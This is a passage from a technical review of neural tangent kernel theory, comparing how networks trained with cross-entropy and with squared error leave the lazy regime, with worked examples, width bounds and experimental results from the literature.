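This factor does not depend on the loss, so any loss that moves the output to f changes the kernel by the same amount. The choice of loss matters only because it determines how far the output moves. Squared error moves it to the target, and logistic loss trained to a small value ε moves it to about ln(1/ε).

| a | Kernel growth, squared error with target 1 | Kernel growth, logistic loss at 10⁻³ | Logistic loss at which the kernel has doubled |
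|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 260% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 7% | 3 · 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.06% | about 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |

The kernel doubles when the output f reaches 2√3 a², or about 3.46a². This is about 31 at a = 3 and 346 at a = 10. Since the loss is about e^(−f), it must fall to about exp(−3.46a²) for the kernel to double.

At a = 3, training with logistic loss to 10⁻³ changes the kernel almost fifty times as much as training with squared error, because the output reaches 6.9 instead of 1. Squared error with a target of 7 would change the kernel by 7.3%, about as much as logistic loss does. If logistic loss is stopped at 0.31, where the output is 1, the kernel changes by only 0.15%.

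The gap between the linearised and true outputs indicates how lazy the model still is at each stage. With a = 3 and a logistic loss of 10⁻³, u₊ has grown from 3 to 3.62 and u₋ has fallen from 3 to 2.49. At these weights the linearised model outputs 6.79, while the true output is 6.91. When the kernel has doubled, u₊ is 5.80 and u₋ is 1.55, and the linearised model outputs 25.5, while the true output is 31.2.

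Reaching such outputs at a constant learning rate takes a very long time, roughly e^f divided by the kernel. At a = 3, the loss falls to 10⁻³ after about 13 units of time, but the kernel doubles only after about 2.5 · 10¹¹. The convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs reached a loss of 0.00003. In the one-example model, the kernel doubles before the loss gets that low only if a is below about 1.7.

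### The boundary for D layers

The full model of Moroshko and colleagues has many inputs and D layers. It computes a linear function of its input,

f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = u₊ᵢ^D − u₋ᵢ^D,

and all the weights start at a, so the initial output is zero. They call it a diagonal linear network, because each hidden unit connects to only one unit in the next layer. With D = 2 it is the model that Woodworth and colleagues solved for squared error.

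Moroshko and colleagues use the exponential loss e^(−yf), averaged over the examples, which behaves like logistic loss at large margins. They train until the loss reaches ε, divide the coefficients by the margin, and ask what classifier they obtain as a goes to infinity and ε goes to zero together. The answer depends on how fast ε falls:

- If log(1/ε) grows more slowly than a^D, the limit is the separator with the smallest sum of squared coefficients (the smallest ℓ₂ norm). This is the kernel max-margin classifier.
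- If log(1/ε) is close to a^D/μ for some fixed number μ, the limit minimises a penalty Q_μ that lies between the ℓ₂ norm and the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values.
- If log(1/ε) grows faster than a^D, the limit is the separator with the smallest ℓ₁ norm.

They write the boundary as ε = exp(−Θ(a^D)), where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

A rough argument explains the boundary. At loss ε the margin is about log(1/ε), so the coefficients must be of that order. The slope of u^D at u = a is Da^(D−1), so each weight must move by about log(1/ε)/(Da^(D−1)), which is a fraction log(1/ε)/(Da^D) of its starting size a. The features stay nearly fixed only while this fraction is small.

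The loss at the boundary depends strongly on depth and scale. For a = 3, a^D is 9 with two layers and 81 with four, so the boundary is near a loss of e^(−9), or about 0.0001, in the shallower network and about e^(−81), or 10⁻³⁵, in the deeper one. When a is below 1, extra layers raise the loss at the boundary, because a^D shrinks with depth. Larger initial weights speed up training, but the proven bound on the loss improves only by a factor of a^(2D−2), which does not compensate for a target loss that shrinks exponentially in a^D.

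The results for the kernel regime need only separable data. At the edge of that regime and beyond it, Moroshko and colleagues also assume that the support vectors, the examples closest to the decision boundary, stay the same. From some time in the kernel regime until training stops, every example that is not a support vector at the end must remain further from the decision boundary than the closest examples, by a fixed proportion. The linearised model satisfies this condition for almost all datasets, so a network that violates it has still left the kernel regime, but the theorem does not identify its classifier.

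### From the kernel classifier to the sparse one

Q_μ is, apart from a constant factor, the penalty that Woodworth and colleagues found for squared error, with μ in place of a^D. With the exponential loss, the number that decides where between the two norms the solution falls is

μ = a^D / log(1/ε),

so training to a lower loss does what a smaller initialisation does under squared error. For example, a two-layer network with a = 3 and a loss of 10⁻³ has μ = 1.3. With a single example, its coefficients have the same direction as those found by squared error with a target of 1 and an initialisation of about 1.14.

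One example with two inputs makes the transition visible. Let x = (1, 2), with label +1. The kernel max-margin classifier has coefficients in the ratio 1 to 2, so it uses both inputs, and the ℓ₁ classifier uses only the second. For D = 2, the equations of Moroshko and colleagues give β₁ = 2a² sinh(q) and β₂ = 2a² sinh(2q), where q starts at zero and increases throughout training. The ratio β₂/β₁ equals 2cosh(q), so it starts at 2 and has no upper limit. Working out the exponential loss at which it passes 4 and 20 gives:

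| a | Loss when β₂ = 4β₁ | Loss when β₂ = 20β₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 3 · 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻³⁵⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹²² | 10⁻³¹⁸⁹ |

The model with a = 0.1 almost ignores the first input by the time the loss falls to 10⁻⁴. With a = 3, the ratio stays almost exactly at its kernel value in any realistic run, and is 2.006 at a loss of 10⁻³. All three models converge to the same limit if training continues forever.

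Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data*, explain this behaviour geometrically. Gradient flow on the weights of a diagonal network is equivalent to mirror flow on its coefficients, which is a form of gradient flow that measures distance with a chosen convex function, the potential. For D = 2 the potential is the penalty of Woodworth and colleagues. The coefficients therefore move at first as they would in an ordinary linear model, and the potential's ℓ₁ shape matters only once the coefficients are large.

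Pesme and colleagues prove that, on separable data and with an exponentially decaying loss, only the shape of the potential at infinity affects the limiting direction, because the coefficients diverge. Under squared error the coefficients stop at a finite distance, so the shape of the potential around the starting point also matters. Pesme and colleagues leave open how fast the direction converges to its limit.

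With more than two layers, the late-time limit is harder to identify. Since ‖u‖² is a sum of terms |βᵢ|^(2/D), the theorem of Lyu and Li leads to a KKT point of a max-margin problem with exponent 2/D, which favours sparse solutions more strongly than the ℓ₁ norm does. This point can differ from the ℓ₁ classifier that Moroshko and colleagues obtain when log(1/ε) grows faster than a^D. The two theorems do not conflict, because the condition on support vectors fails whenever the ℓ₁ classifier is not a KKT point of the other problem. The theorem of Pesme and colleagues does not cover these deeper networks.

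The training algorithm also affects the classifier a network reaches late in training. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the max-margin analysis to homogeneous networks trained with mirror flow. In a two-layer network, a mirror potential that favours sparse coefficients left fewer neurons active than a smoothed homogeneous potential.

### Simulations at extreme losses

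Moroshko and colleagues simulated diagonal networks on datasets of three points in three dimensions. They divided each gradient by the current loss, which stops the steps from shrinking, and kept the learning rate below 10⁻³ so that the path stayed close to gradient flow.

In the simplest dataset, the same examples are support vectors for the ℓ₂ and the ℓ₁ classifier. With D = 2 and a = 100, the classifier first moved to the ℓ₂ solution, then followed the minimisers of Q_μ as μ fell, and finally reached the ℓ₁ solution. The path for a = 10,000 was indistinguishable. With small initial weights, the classifier went to the ℓ₁ solution without first moving to the ℓ₂ one.

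The losses along the way were far outside the range of normal training:

| Initialisation | Position on the path | μ | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 100 | just past the ℓ₂ solution | 0.5 | about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ |
| a = 100 | close to the ℓ₁ solution | 0.001 | 10 to the power of about −4 million |
| a = 1 | close to the ℓ₁ solution | 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

In the one-example model, μ = 0.5 corresponds to an output of 2a², where the kernel has grown by 41%. The kernel has therefore changed substantially when the simulated classifier visibly leaves the ℓ₂ solution.

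The results on the other datasets were less orderly. In one, several separators shared the smallest ℓ₁ norm, and the initial scale determined which one the network approached. In another, the support vectors had to change along the way, and the network left the Q_μ path at about μ = 0.04, even with very large initial weights. With D = 3, the network first went to the ℓ₂ solution and stayed near the Q_μ path for a while, then turned towards the solution with exponent 2/3. On one dataset, small initial weights led it into a local minimum.

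Moroshko and colleagues also measured how far training must go to bring the ℓ₁ norm within 5% of its minimum. The required log(1/ε) grew in proportion to a^D, as the theory predicts, even at small initial scales where the theorem does not apply. At the same a^D, deeper networks reached this point at a higher loss. The theory also suggests that as the tolerance shrinks, log(1/ε) must grow exponentially for D = 2, while polynomial growth is enough for D > 2. Starting from very small weights also helps, but it slows early training.

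They concluded that at moderate initial scales and realistic losses, even these tiny problems matched neither the kernel limit nor the late-time limit. This is the most useful result for practice because it means a network can leave the lazy regime and still be far from the classifier that the late-time theorems describe.

Real networks can reach extremely small losses if the learning rate increases as the loss falls. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits this way, and after 9,000 epochs the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small to represent in standard double-precision arithmetic. The normalised margin was about 0.0012 after 10,000 epochs, compared with 0.00018 at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The margin was still growing at the constant rate, which shows how slowly ordinary training approaches the limit. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and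 Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that weight decay can force the transition out of the lazy regime without such tiny losses.

### A rough estimate for wide networks

Most lazy networks are lazy because they are wide, not because a is large. No equally precise theorem covers them, but there is a heuristic argument that √n plays the same role as a^D in a network of width n.

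The curvature of a wide network is of order 1/√n and its slopes are of order one, as Liu and colleagues showed, and *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* gives the same bound on the curvature near w₀ up to a logarithmic factor. The slopes therefore change by about the distance travelled divided by √n. If the parameters must travel a distance of the same order as the logits, which are about ln(1/ε), the relative change in the kernel is of order

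ln(1/ε) / √n.

A network of width n leaves the lazy regime when its cross-entropy loss falls to about exp(−√n). Ignoring constants, this is about 5 · 10⁻⁵ at width 100, 2 · 10⁻¹⁴ at width 1,000 and 4 · 10⁻⁴⁴ at width 10,000. These figures are heuristic, and the exponent could be wrong by a large factor.

The weakest part of this estimate is its assumption about distance. To produce a vector of logits f on the training set, the parameters of the linearised model must move a distance √(fᵀK⁻¹f), where K is the initial kernel matrix. This distance can be as large as ‖f‖/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, so in the worst case the estimate becomes exp(−√(nλ)), again without constants. If λ is 0.01 instead of 1, the distance is ten times as long, and at width 10,000 the critical loss rises from 4 · 10⁻⁴⁴ to 5 · 10⁻⁵, which ordinary training can reach.

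Small eigenvalues are common. In the linearised VGG-11 of Chizat and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue was roughly 5,000 times the smallest. The weights would therefore have to move about 70 times as far to fit labels along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as along the one with the largest. More training examples increase the distance, since ‖f‖ grows with their number and similar images with different labels produce small eigenvalues.

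The lower bound on the kernel in Yu and colleagues' proof also compares the logit with the square root of the width, but it supports the estimate from one side only, because the kernel may change much sooner than the bound requires. For a logit of 10, about the largest likely in their experiment, at width 2,000, the heuristic gives a relative change of about 0.2 when λ is of order one, and more when λ is smaller.

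## Why can a classifier stay lazy at a smaller width than a regressor?

With logistic loss, a network can provably stay near its initialisation at a width that grows only with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Early theorems for squared error needed a width that grows with the sixth power of that number. However, the squared-error guarantee lasts for ever, while the logistic one lasts only until the training loss reaches a level chosen in advance. The smaller width therefore doesn't contradict the view that cross-entropy pulls networks out of the lazy regime.

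### A width that grows logarithmically

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, study the same network as Du and colleagues, with m ReLU neurons, a prefactor of 1/√m and output weights fixed at ±1. They use inputs of length one and train the hidden weights with logistic loss.

Their assumption is that the initial tangent kernel can separate the two classes. Formally, some function v assigns to each possible initial weight vector z a direction v(z), of length at most 1, such that every training example satisfies

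yᵢ · E[(v(z) · xᵢ) 1(z · xᵢ > 0)] ≥ γ.

Here z is a standard Gaussian vector, and 1(z · xᵢ > 0) equals 1 if a neuron with weights z is on for input xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The margin γ measures how fast all the outputs can move towards their correct labels at once. It cannot exceed ½, because a random neuron is on for any given input with probability ½. It is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, but it can be tiny.

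Given a target loss ε and a probability δ that controls the chance of failure, let

r = 4 (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) / γ,

where n is the number of examples. Theorem 2.2 says that if the width m is at least 4096 r²/γ⁶ and the step size η is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ

- the training loss, averaged over the first ⌈2r²/(ηε)⌉ steps, is at most ε, and
- no neuron moves further than 4r/(γ√m) during those steps.

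The width grows like 1/γ⁸, because r contains 1/γ, but only like ln n in the number of examples n and like ln²(1/ε) in the target loss ε.

For 1,000 examples, ε = δ = 0.01 and the best possible margin of ½, the formula gives a width of about 2.1 billion neurons. Increasing the number of examples to a million raises this to about 2.5 billion, but multiplies the width in Du and colleagues' theorem by 10¹⁸. No practical layer has billions of neurons, so the advance is in how the width scales with the number of examples.

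A network of the minimum width is lazy during those steps. At that width, the bound on each neuron's movement is γ²/16, or 1/64 for γ = ½, so only about 1% of the neurons can switch on or off for any given input.

### Why so little movement is enough

The proof compares the trained weights with a reference point at distance r from w₀, in the direction that v describes. In the linearised model, moving that far raises every margin by about rγ, which is enough to outweigh the random initial output and bring the loss down to ε/4. Gradient descent then keeps the weights close to the reference point, and so within about 2.4r of w₀, for the whole run.

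The total movement is of order ln(1/ε)/γ, apart from a small term in n, and is spread across the neurons, so each one moves by an amount proportional to 1/√m.

The theorem's condition on m follows from counting the neurons that switch. If no neuron moves further than R, about mR of them can switch for a given input. Each started within R of its switching point, so it changes the comparison by at most R/√m, and together they change it by about √m R². With R = 4r/(γ√m), keeping this total below a quarter of rγ requires m ≥ 4096 r²/γ⁶.

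The logistic loss also helps because its slope is never larger than the loss itself, so nearly solved examples barely change the weights. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to extend the result to deep networks. Its proof only requires the gap between the network and its linear approximation to be below ⅛, however small the target loss ε. An earlier proof required the gap to shrink with ε, which led to a width of order ε⁻¹⁴.

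For example, at a logistic loss of 0.0001 the slope is also about 0.0001, so an output error of ⅛ changes the loss by about an eighth of its value. At a squared error of 0.0001 the slope is 0.014, and the same output error would raise the loss by at least 60 times its value. The logistic loss's smaller slope helps here, but in the proof of Chizat and colleagues it was too small relative to the loss to give an exponential rate of convergence.

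The exponential tail of the logistic loss also helps keep the required width small. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (Taheri and Thrampoulidis, 2023) requires a width proportional to ln⁴T for T steps of training with logistic loss. For a loss that falls off like 1/u, where u is the margin, the same argument requires T⁴, because the margins must grow much larger for the loss to become equally small. At 1,000 steps, ln⁴T is about 2,300 and T⁴ is 10¹².

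### Separating classes or matching targets

A regressor has to match every target exactly, which can require its parameters to move far even when the classes are easy to separate. Suppose a linearised model has two parameters, initial outputs of zero, and two training examples, both labelled +1, whose gradients are (1, 0) and (2, 0.01). Moving the first parameter by 4.6 gives outputs of 4.6 and 9.2, which brings the logistic loss on both examples to 0.01 or less. To fit a target of 1 on both examples, squared error has to move the first parameter by 1 and the second by −100, because moving only the first would make the second output 2.

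The smallest eigenvalue of this model's kernel matrix is about 0.00002, and the regressor has to move its outputs in the corresponding direction, which requires a large change in the weights. The classifier avoids this because cross-entropy does not penalise a correct output for being too large.

The theorem of Du and colleagues therefore depends on λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. Their bound on each neuron's movement is

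√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ₀),

where u(0) is the vector of initial outputs. Over all the neurons this adds up to a total distance of order n/λ₀, compared with ln(1/ε)/γ for the classifier. Adding training data can only lower λ₀ or leave it unchanged, and according to Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, it tends to zero as the dataset grows without limit. An extra example that agrees with its neighbours may leave the margin unchanged.

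Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki (2019), in *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems*, made this argument before Ji and Telgarsky. They showed that separability requires the kernel to be positive only on combinations of examples that the labels allow, which are a small part of the whole space. Their width requirement was still polynomial in 1/ε.

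### When the advantage disappears

The classifier's advantage depends on the labels. If the second example in the two-parameter model has the label −1 instead, the parameters must move about 300 either to reach a margin of 1 or to fit targets of +1 and −1 exactly. To reach a logistic loss of 0.01, they must then move 4.6 times as far.

Ji and Telgarsky proved that random labels have a similar effect. With probability 0.9, the margin is at most 1/√(20n), so the width their formula requires grows at least as fast as n⁴. For 1,000 randomly labelled examples, it is more than 10²⁴ neurons. Chen and colleagues need a width of order n¹² if they assume only that inputs with different labels are some fixed distance apart.

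Structured labels can keep the margin large. In the noisy 2-XOR problem, the label depends on which of the first two inputs is non-zero, and the other d − 2 inputs are random signs. The dataset can contain up to 2^d points, but the margin γ is at least 1/(60d), so 1/γ grows only like the logarithm of the dataset's size. The width of a lazy network must still grow somewhat with 1/γ. Ji and Telgarsky showed that a network with at most √(d − 2)/4 neurons has an even chance of starting with features that cannot separate four particular points.

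Lazy training also needs more examples on this kind of problem. A kernel method needs about d² examples to learn it, but Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, proved that about d are enough for a constant-width network with quadratic activations, if the training steps are large enough to take it far from initialisation.

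### The requirements side by side

Later work has lowered the width required for both losses. For logistic loss, Taheri and Thrampoulidis reduced the dependence on the margin from γ⁻⁸ to γ⁻⁴ for smooth activations. For deep ReLU networks, Li and colleagues reduced the depth factor from L²² to L¹⁶, where L is the number of layers. For squared error, *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) gives a partly computer-checked theorem that requires a width of order n⁴/λ₀⁴.

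| Result | Loss | Network | Sufficient width, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Squared error | One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ |
| *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* | Squared error | One hidden layer | n⁴/λ₀⁴ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Logistic | One hidden layer, ReLU | 1/γ⁸ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Logistic | One hidden layer, smooth | 1/γ⁴ |
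| Chen and colleagues | Logistic | L layers, ReLU | L²²/γ⁸ |
| Li and colleagues | Logistic | L layers, ReLU | L¹⁶/γ⁸ |
| Taheri and colleagues | Logistic | L hidden layers, smooth | 1/γ^(6L+4) |

The table overstates the effect of the loss, because the theorems it lists also differ in their assumptions about the data. The squared-error theorems hold for any targets, while the logistic ones hold only for labels that the kernel separates with margin γ.

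With stronger assumptions or better proofs, squared error needs much less width. Li and colleagues cite a result by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi in which gradient descent converges once the number of parameters exceeds the square of the number of examples, or about a million parameters for 1,000 examples. *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size* (2025) cites a 2021 proof in which the number of neurons grows more slowly than n². Taheri and Thrampoulidis cite a squared-error result that needs only logarithmic width when the kernel matrix has low rank.

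Bounds that use only the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, are pessimistic because real targets may lie mostly along directions that the kernel learns quickly. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) starts from a convergence theorem that needs a width of order λ_min⁻² and seeks a bound that matches measured training curves more closely.

Squared error can also train a good lazy classifier. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers*, analyse ReLU networks with one hidden layer in the kernel regime, trained on targets of +1 and −1. If a gap separates the regions that the two classes occupy, the chance that the network makes any errors on new data falls exponentially with n, apart from a term that shrinks as the width grows. Classification needs only correct signs, but Hu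 and colleagues still assume a width much larger than n. Ji and Telgarsky left open whether a result like their own holds for regression.

### Fixing the loss or fixing the width

Yu and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel of a network of any fixed width eventually moves away from its infinite-width limit under cross-entropy. The theorem of Ji and Telgarsky is consistent with this because it fixes the target loss first and then chooses a width large enough to reach it. Solving their condition for the loss shows how far a network of given width m can go:

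ln(4/ε) = γ⁴√m/256 − √(2 ln(4n/δ)).

The lowest loss that the theorem covers therefore shrinks like exp(−γ⁴√m/256). The heuristic limit for wide networks in the previous section also shrinks exponentially in √m, but with a much larger constant in the exponent. The number of steps covered grows exponentially with √m but is finite at every width, so the divergence can still happen afterwards. By contrast, the squared-error bound of Du and colleagues on each neuron's movement depends on neither the time nor the loss level.

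Real training is closest to the fixed-width case of Yu and colleagues, stopped early, because practitioners do not widen a network to suit the final loss and eventually stop training. As Taheri and colleagues note, they often continue until the training loss is close to zero.

Practical widths are also far below those the theorems require for either loss. For 1,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and γ = ½, Ji and Telgarsky's formula gives no guarantee below about 700 million neurons, even for a target loss near 1. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* gives a width of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons for its squared-error theorem on small examples. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a narrower network may still be lazy when training stops. Checking this requires measuring how far its weights and kernel have moved.

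## Do experiments show cross-entropy networks leaving the lazy regime more readily?

Experiments give some support, mostly indirect, to the claim that cross-entropy networks leave the lazy regime more readily. The study that states the claim most plainly compares test errors, which are a poor guide to whether a network is lazy. The studies that track the tangent kernel itself use one loss at a time. The clearest difference between the two losses is that cross-entropy training can recover at much larger learning rates than squared-error training can.

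### The claim and the task behind it

Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Is deeper better?*, wanted to know when deep networks generalise better than shallow ones, and compared the two losses only in a supplement. Their inputs are vectors of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on products of k of those numbers:

- A k-local label is the sign of a single product of k fixed inputs, so the other inputs are irrelevant.
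- A k-global label is the sign of a sum of d such products, formed by shifting the k positions along the vector, so every input matters.

Suppose k = 2 and the input is (1, −2, 0.5, 3). If the local label uses the first two numbers, their product is −2, so the input belongs to the negative class. The global label adds the products of neighbouring numbers, with the last number wrapping round to the first. These products are −2, −1, 1.5 and 3, which add up to 1.5, so the input belongs to the positive class.

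The networks were fully connected, with one or seven hidden layers of 100 to 2,000 ReLU neurons. Mori and Ueda used cross-validation to choose the learning rate for each network that gave the fewest errors on held-out examples. They checked the training error every 50 epochs and stopped training when it reached zero. They also computed the predictions of kernel regression with the infinite-width tangent kernel, which are the predictions a perfectly lazy network would make after training with squared error.

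With cross-entropy, the finite networks learned 2-local and 3-local labels on which the kernel almost completely failed. With squared error, their test errors on these labels tended to be closer to the kernel's. The contrast was sharpest for the network with seven layers of width 100 on the 3-local label. It generalised with cross-entropy once it had more than about 15,000 examples, but still failed with squared error at 30,000.

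Mori and Ueda concluded that a network trained with cross-entropy "more easily escapes from the lazy learning regime". They thought this natural because cross-entropy drives the weights to infinity once every training example is correctly classified, whereas under squared error the weights can stay near their initial values.

### What success and failure on local labels mean

A rough count, which is not from the paper, suggests why the kernel fails on local labels. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all inputs alike, so it cannot give more weight to the few that matter. Learning a product of two or three inputs therefore requires estimating a coefficient for every pair or triple. The 2-local task has 500 inputs and so 124,750 pairs, and the 3-local task has 100 inputs and 161,700 triples, both far more than the 10,000 to 30,000 training examples. The 2-global task has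 100 inputs and only 4,950 pairs, and there the kernel did as well as the finite networks or better.

Another obstacle for ReLU networks with one hidden layer is that their tangent kernel contains almost no cubic terms, because only the biases contribute any. This explains why the one-layer kernel failed even on the 3-global label, which has only 9,880 possible triples of its 40 inputs, while the seven-layer kernel learned it.

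A network that learns a local label from so few examples must therefore have left the lazy regime, but failing to learn the label does not show that a network is lazy. With squared error, the seven-layer network of width 500 learned the 3-local label, so it left the lazy regime too. If the network of width 100 had failed because it was lazy, widening it should not have helped.

The narrow network may have been too small, since it has about 71,000 parameters and matching two outputs on each of 30,000 examples imposes 60,000 conditions. Mori and Ueda relate the effect of width to theorems by Ji and Telgarsky and others, in which cross-entropy needs fewer neurons than squared error. But those theorems apply to lazy networks, so they cannot explain how a narrow network learned a label that the kernel fails to learn.

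### Training stopped before the weights could diverge

The explanation based on diverging weights has a timing problem, because Mori and Ueda stopped training at the point where the divergence begins. They checked for this point only every 50 epochs, so a network could have trained for up to 49 epochs more, which is 29,400 steps with 30,000 examples in batches of 50. But the logits grow only logarithmically with time in this phase, so they may have risen by a few units. The supplement describes no separate procedure for squared error, so those runs presumably stopped in the same way.

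Before that point, the two losses behave similarly. Suppose the initial outputs are zero and the labels are +1 and −1. The slope with respect to an example's output is then −y under squared error and −y/2 under logistic loss, so gradient flow starts in the same direction under both losses, but half as fast under logistic loss.

The two networks' training paths separate once some outputs reach order one. Squared error then keeps those outputs near their targets, while cross-entropy lets them keep growing as the network learns the examples it still gets wrong. A cross-entropy network may therefore have larger outputs and have moved further from its initialisation by the time it fits the last example. This mechanism is weaker than weights going to infinity, and test errors cannot confirm it.

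The learning rate seems to matter more. Mori and Ueda trained networks of width 2,000 with cross-entropy at a range of learning rates and found that the test error approached the kernel's when the rate was small. This agreement is weak evidence of laziness on the 2-local label, where the kernel fails to generalise and any network that also fails would match it. It is stronger evidence on the 2-global label, and for the seven-layer network on the 3-global label, because the kernel does well there. So cross-entropy networks can apparently stay lazy until they have fitted all their data, if the learning rate is small enough.

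When labels are local, tuning the learning rate for accuracy favours large steps, because a lazy network cannot learn such labels. If cross-entropy tolerates larger steps than squared error, tuning alone could produce the difference in test error. Mori and Ueda give no learning rates for the squared-error runs and did not measure how far the weights or the kernel moved under either loss.

### Test error is a poor measure of laziness

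The gap between a network's test error and the kernel's can be misleading even on ordinary images. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) compares squared error and cross-entropy on the same CIFAR-10 architectures. Its plain runs used small learning rates and no weight decay, while its tuned runs allowed larger rates, weight decay and early stopping.

| Network | Tangent kernel | Squared error, plain | Cross-entropy, plain | Squared error, tuned | Cross-entropy, tuned |
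|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.1% | 47.8% | 55.0% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| Convolutional, flattened output | 66.6% | 56.7% | 64.3% | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| Convolutional, averaged output | 77.0% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

In the first two rows, the plain cross-entropy networks are within about 3 points of the kernel, while the squared-error networks are about 10 points away. By Mori and Ueda's reasoning, cross-entropy would be the lazier loss in these rows, but squared error would be lazier in the third.

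Much of the 10-point gap between the fully connected squared-error network and the kernel comes from the random function that the network computes before training. Subtracting that function raised the network from 47.8% to 53.2%. Averaging the outputs of 64 such networks, each with its own initialisation, gave about 58%, the same as the kernel.

Tuning also cut cross-entropy's lead over squared error from 7 points to 2 in the fully connected network, and it put squared error ahead in the convolutional network with a flattened output.

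Leaving the lazy regime does not always reduce test error. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that fully connected networks usually did better when they were lazy, while a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did better when it learned features. Test error is therefore not enough to tell whether a network is lazy, and one has to look at its weights or its kernel.

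### Measuring the kernel

Geiger and colleagues did measure the kernel. They trained networks with three hidden layers of width h on 10,000 pictures of clothes, divided into two classes. They subtracted the initial function, multiplied the output by α, and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude. At the end of training they computed the relative change in the kernel,

‖K(w) − K(w₀)‖ / ‖K(w₀)‖.

The results for all widths fell on a single curve when plotted against √h · α. The relative change was about 1 where √h · α was about 1, and in the lazy regime it shrank in proportion to 1/(√h · α), as κ predicts for a network whose prefactor is α/√h. Once √h · α reached 1,000, the test error matched that of a kernel frozen at initialisation.

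The loss in these experiments was neither squared error nor cross-entropy but a smoothed hinge loss,

ℓ = (1/20) · ln(1 + exp(20(1 − yf))).

The loss ℓ is closely related to the logistic loss. If v = 20(yf − 1), then ℓ is one-twentieth of log(1 + exp(−v)), the logistic loss at v. Like cross-entropy, it therefore has an exponential tail and no minimum at any finite output. Training ended only because Geiger and colleagues stopped it when every example had a margin yf above 1. They chose a hinge-type loss because it performs about as well as cross-entropy and avoids an arbitrary time limit on training.

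So a loss with the same kind of tail as cross-entropy follows the scaling predicted for squared error, provided training stops when outputs are of order one. This evidence is direct but comes from a single loss.

Geiger and colleagues also give a heuristic argument for where the boundary lies, which shows how cross-entropy would change it. The signals entering the hidden neurons change at a rate of order 1/(√h · α). Lazy training fits the data in a time that does not depend on h or α, so the total change is also of order 1/(√h · α).

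If training continues to a small cross-entropy loss ε, this change grows by a factor of ln(1/ε), as in the earlier estimate for wide networks. At √h · α = 1,000, the change is about 0.7% for a loss of 10⁻³ and 2% for 10⁻⁹. These figures are an extrapolation that ignores constant factors, but they suggest a network this far inside the lazy regime would stay there under either loss.

The choice of kernel measure can also create or hide a difference between losses. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) uses two quantities from *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. Kernel distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices, and kernel velocity is the rate at which the kernel changes by this measure. If every entry of the kernel doubles, the kernel distance is zero, but the relative change used by Geiger and colleagues is 100%. When a homogeneous network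 trains for a long time with cross-entropy, its weights can keep growing while their direction settles, and kernel distance would not reflect that growth.

By these measures, the kernel typically moves fastest at the start of training. Diverging logits appear late, so they cannot cause this early movement.

The answer also depends on whether the kernel is computed from the logits or the probabilities. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* shows this on a toy problem with three classes, where the kernel of the logits stayed constant during training but the kernel of the softmax outputs did not. Measuring the softmax kernel would make a lazy classifier appear to have left the lazy regime.

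The same paper's repeat of Yu and colleagues' digit experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a minimum at infinity. With smoothed labels, which make the best logits finite, the kernel no longer diverged, but it settled clearly away from its initial value. A penalty of strength 0.01 on the distance from w₀ kept the kernel almost constant even in a fairly narrow network.

A finite minimum was therefore not enough to keep this network lazy. This is consistent with the theory, because the required width grows as the PL constant shrinks, and label smoothing can leave that constant very small. Neither version of the experiment includes a squared-error run, so the two versions show how cross-entropy changes the kernel but not how much less the kernel would have changed under squared error.

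### Softmax temperature

Agarwala and colleagues multiplied the logits by a constant β, the inverse of the softmax temperature. Because β scales the network's output, changing it can make a cross-entropy network lazy or rich without changing the loss function.

Comparing their learning curves with those of the linearised model gives more direct evidence than test error does. They estimate that non-linear behaviour starts after a number of gradient steps proportional to 1/(βη), where η is the learning rate. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, they found that the best learning rate was proportional to 1/β. At its best learning rate, a network therefore departs from its linearisation after roughly the same number of steps for any β.

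At the best learning rate, the logits change substantially after a number of steps proportional to their initial size divided by β. A network with a large β has therefore learned a good deal by the time its kernel starts to change, while one with a small β has barely begun.

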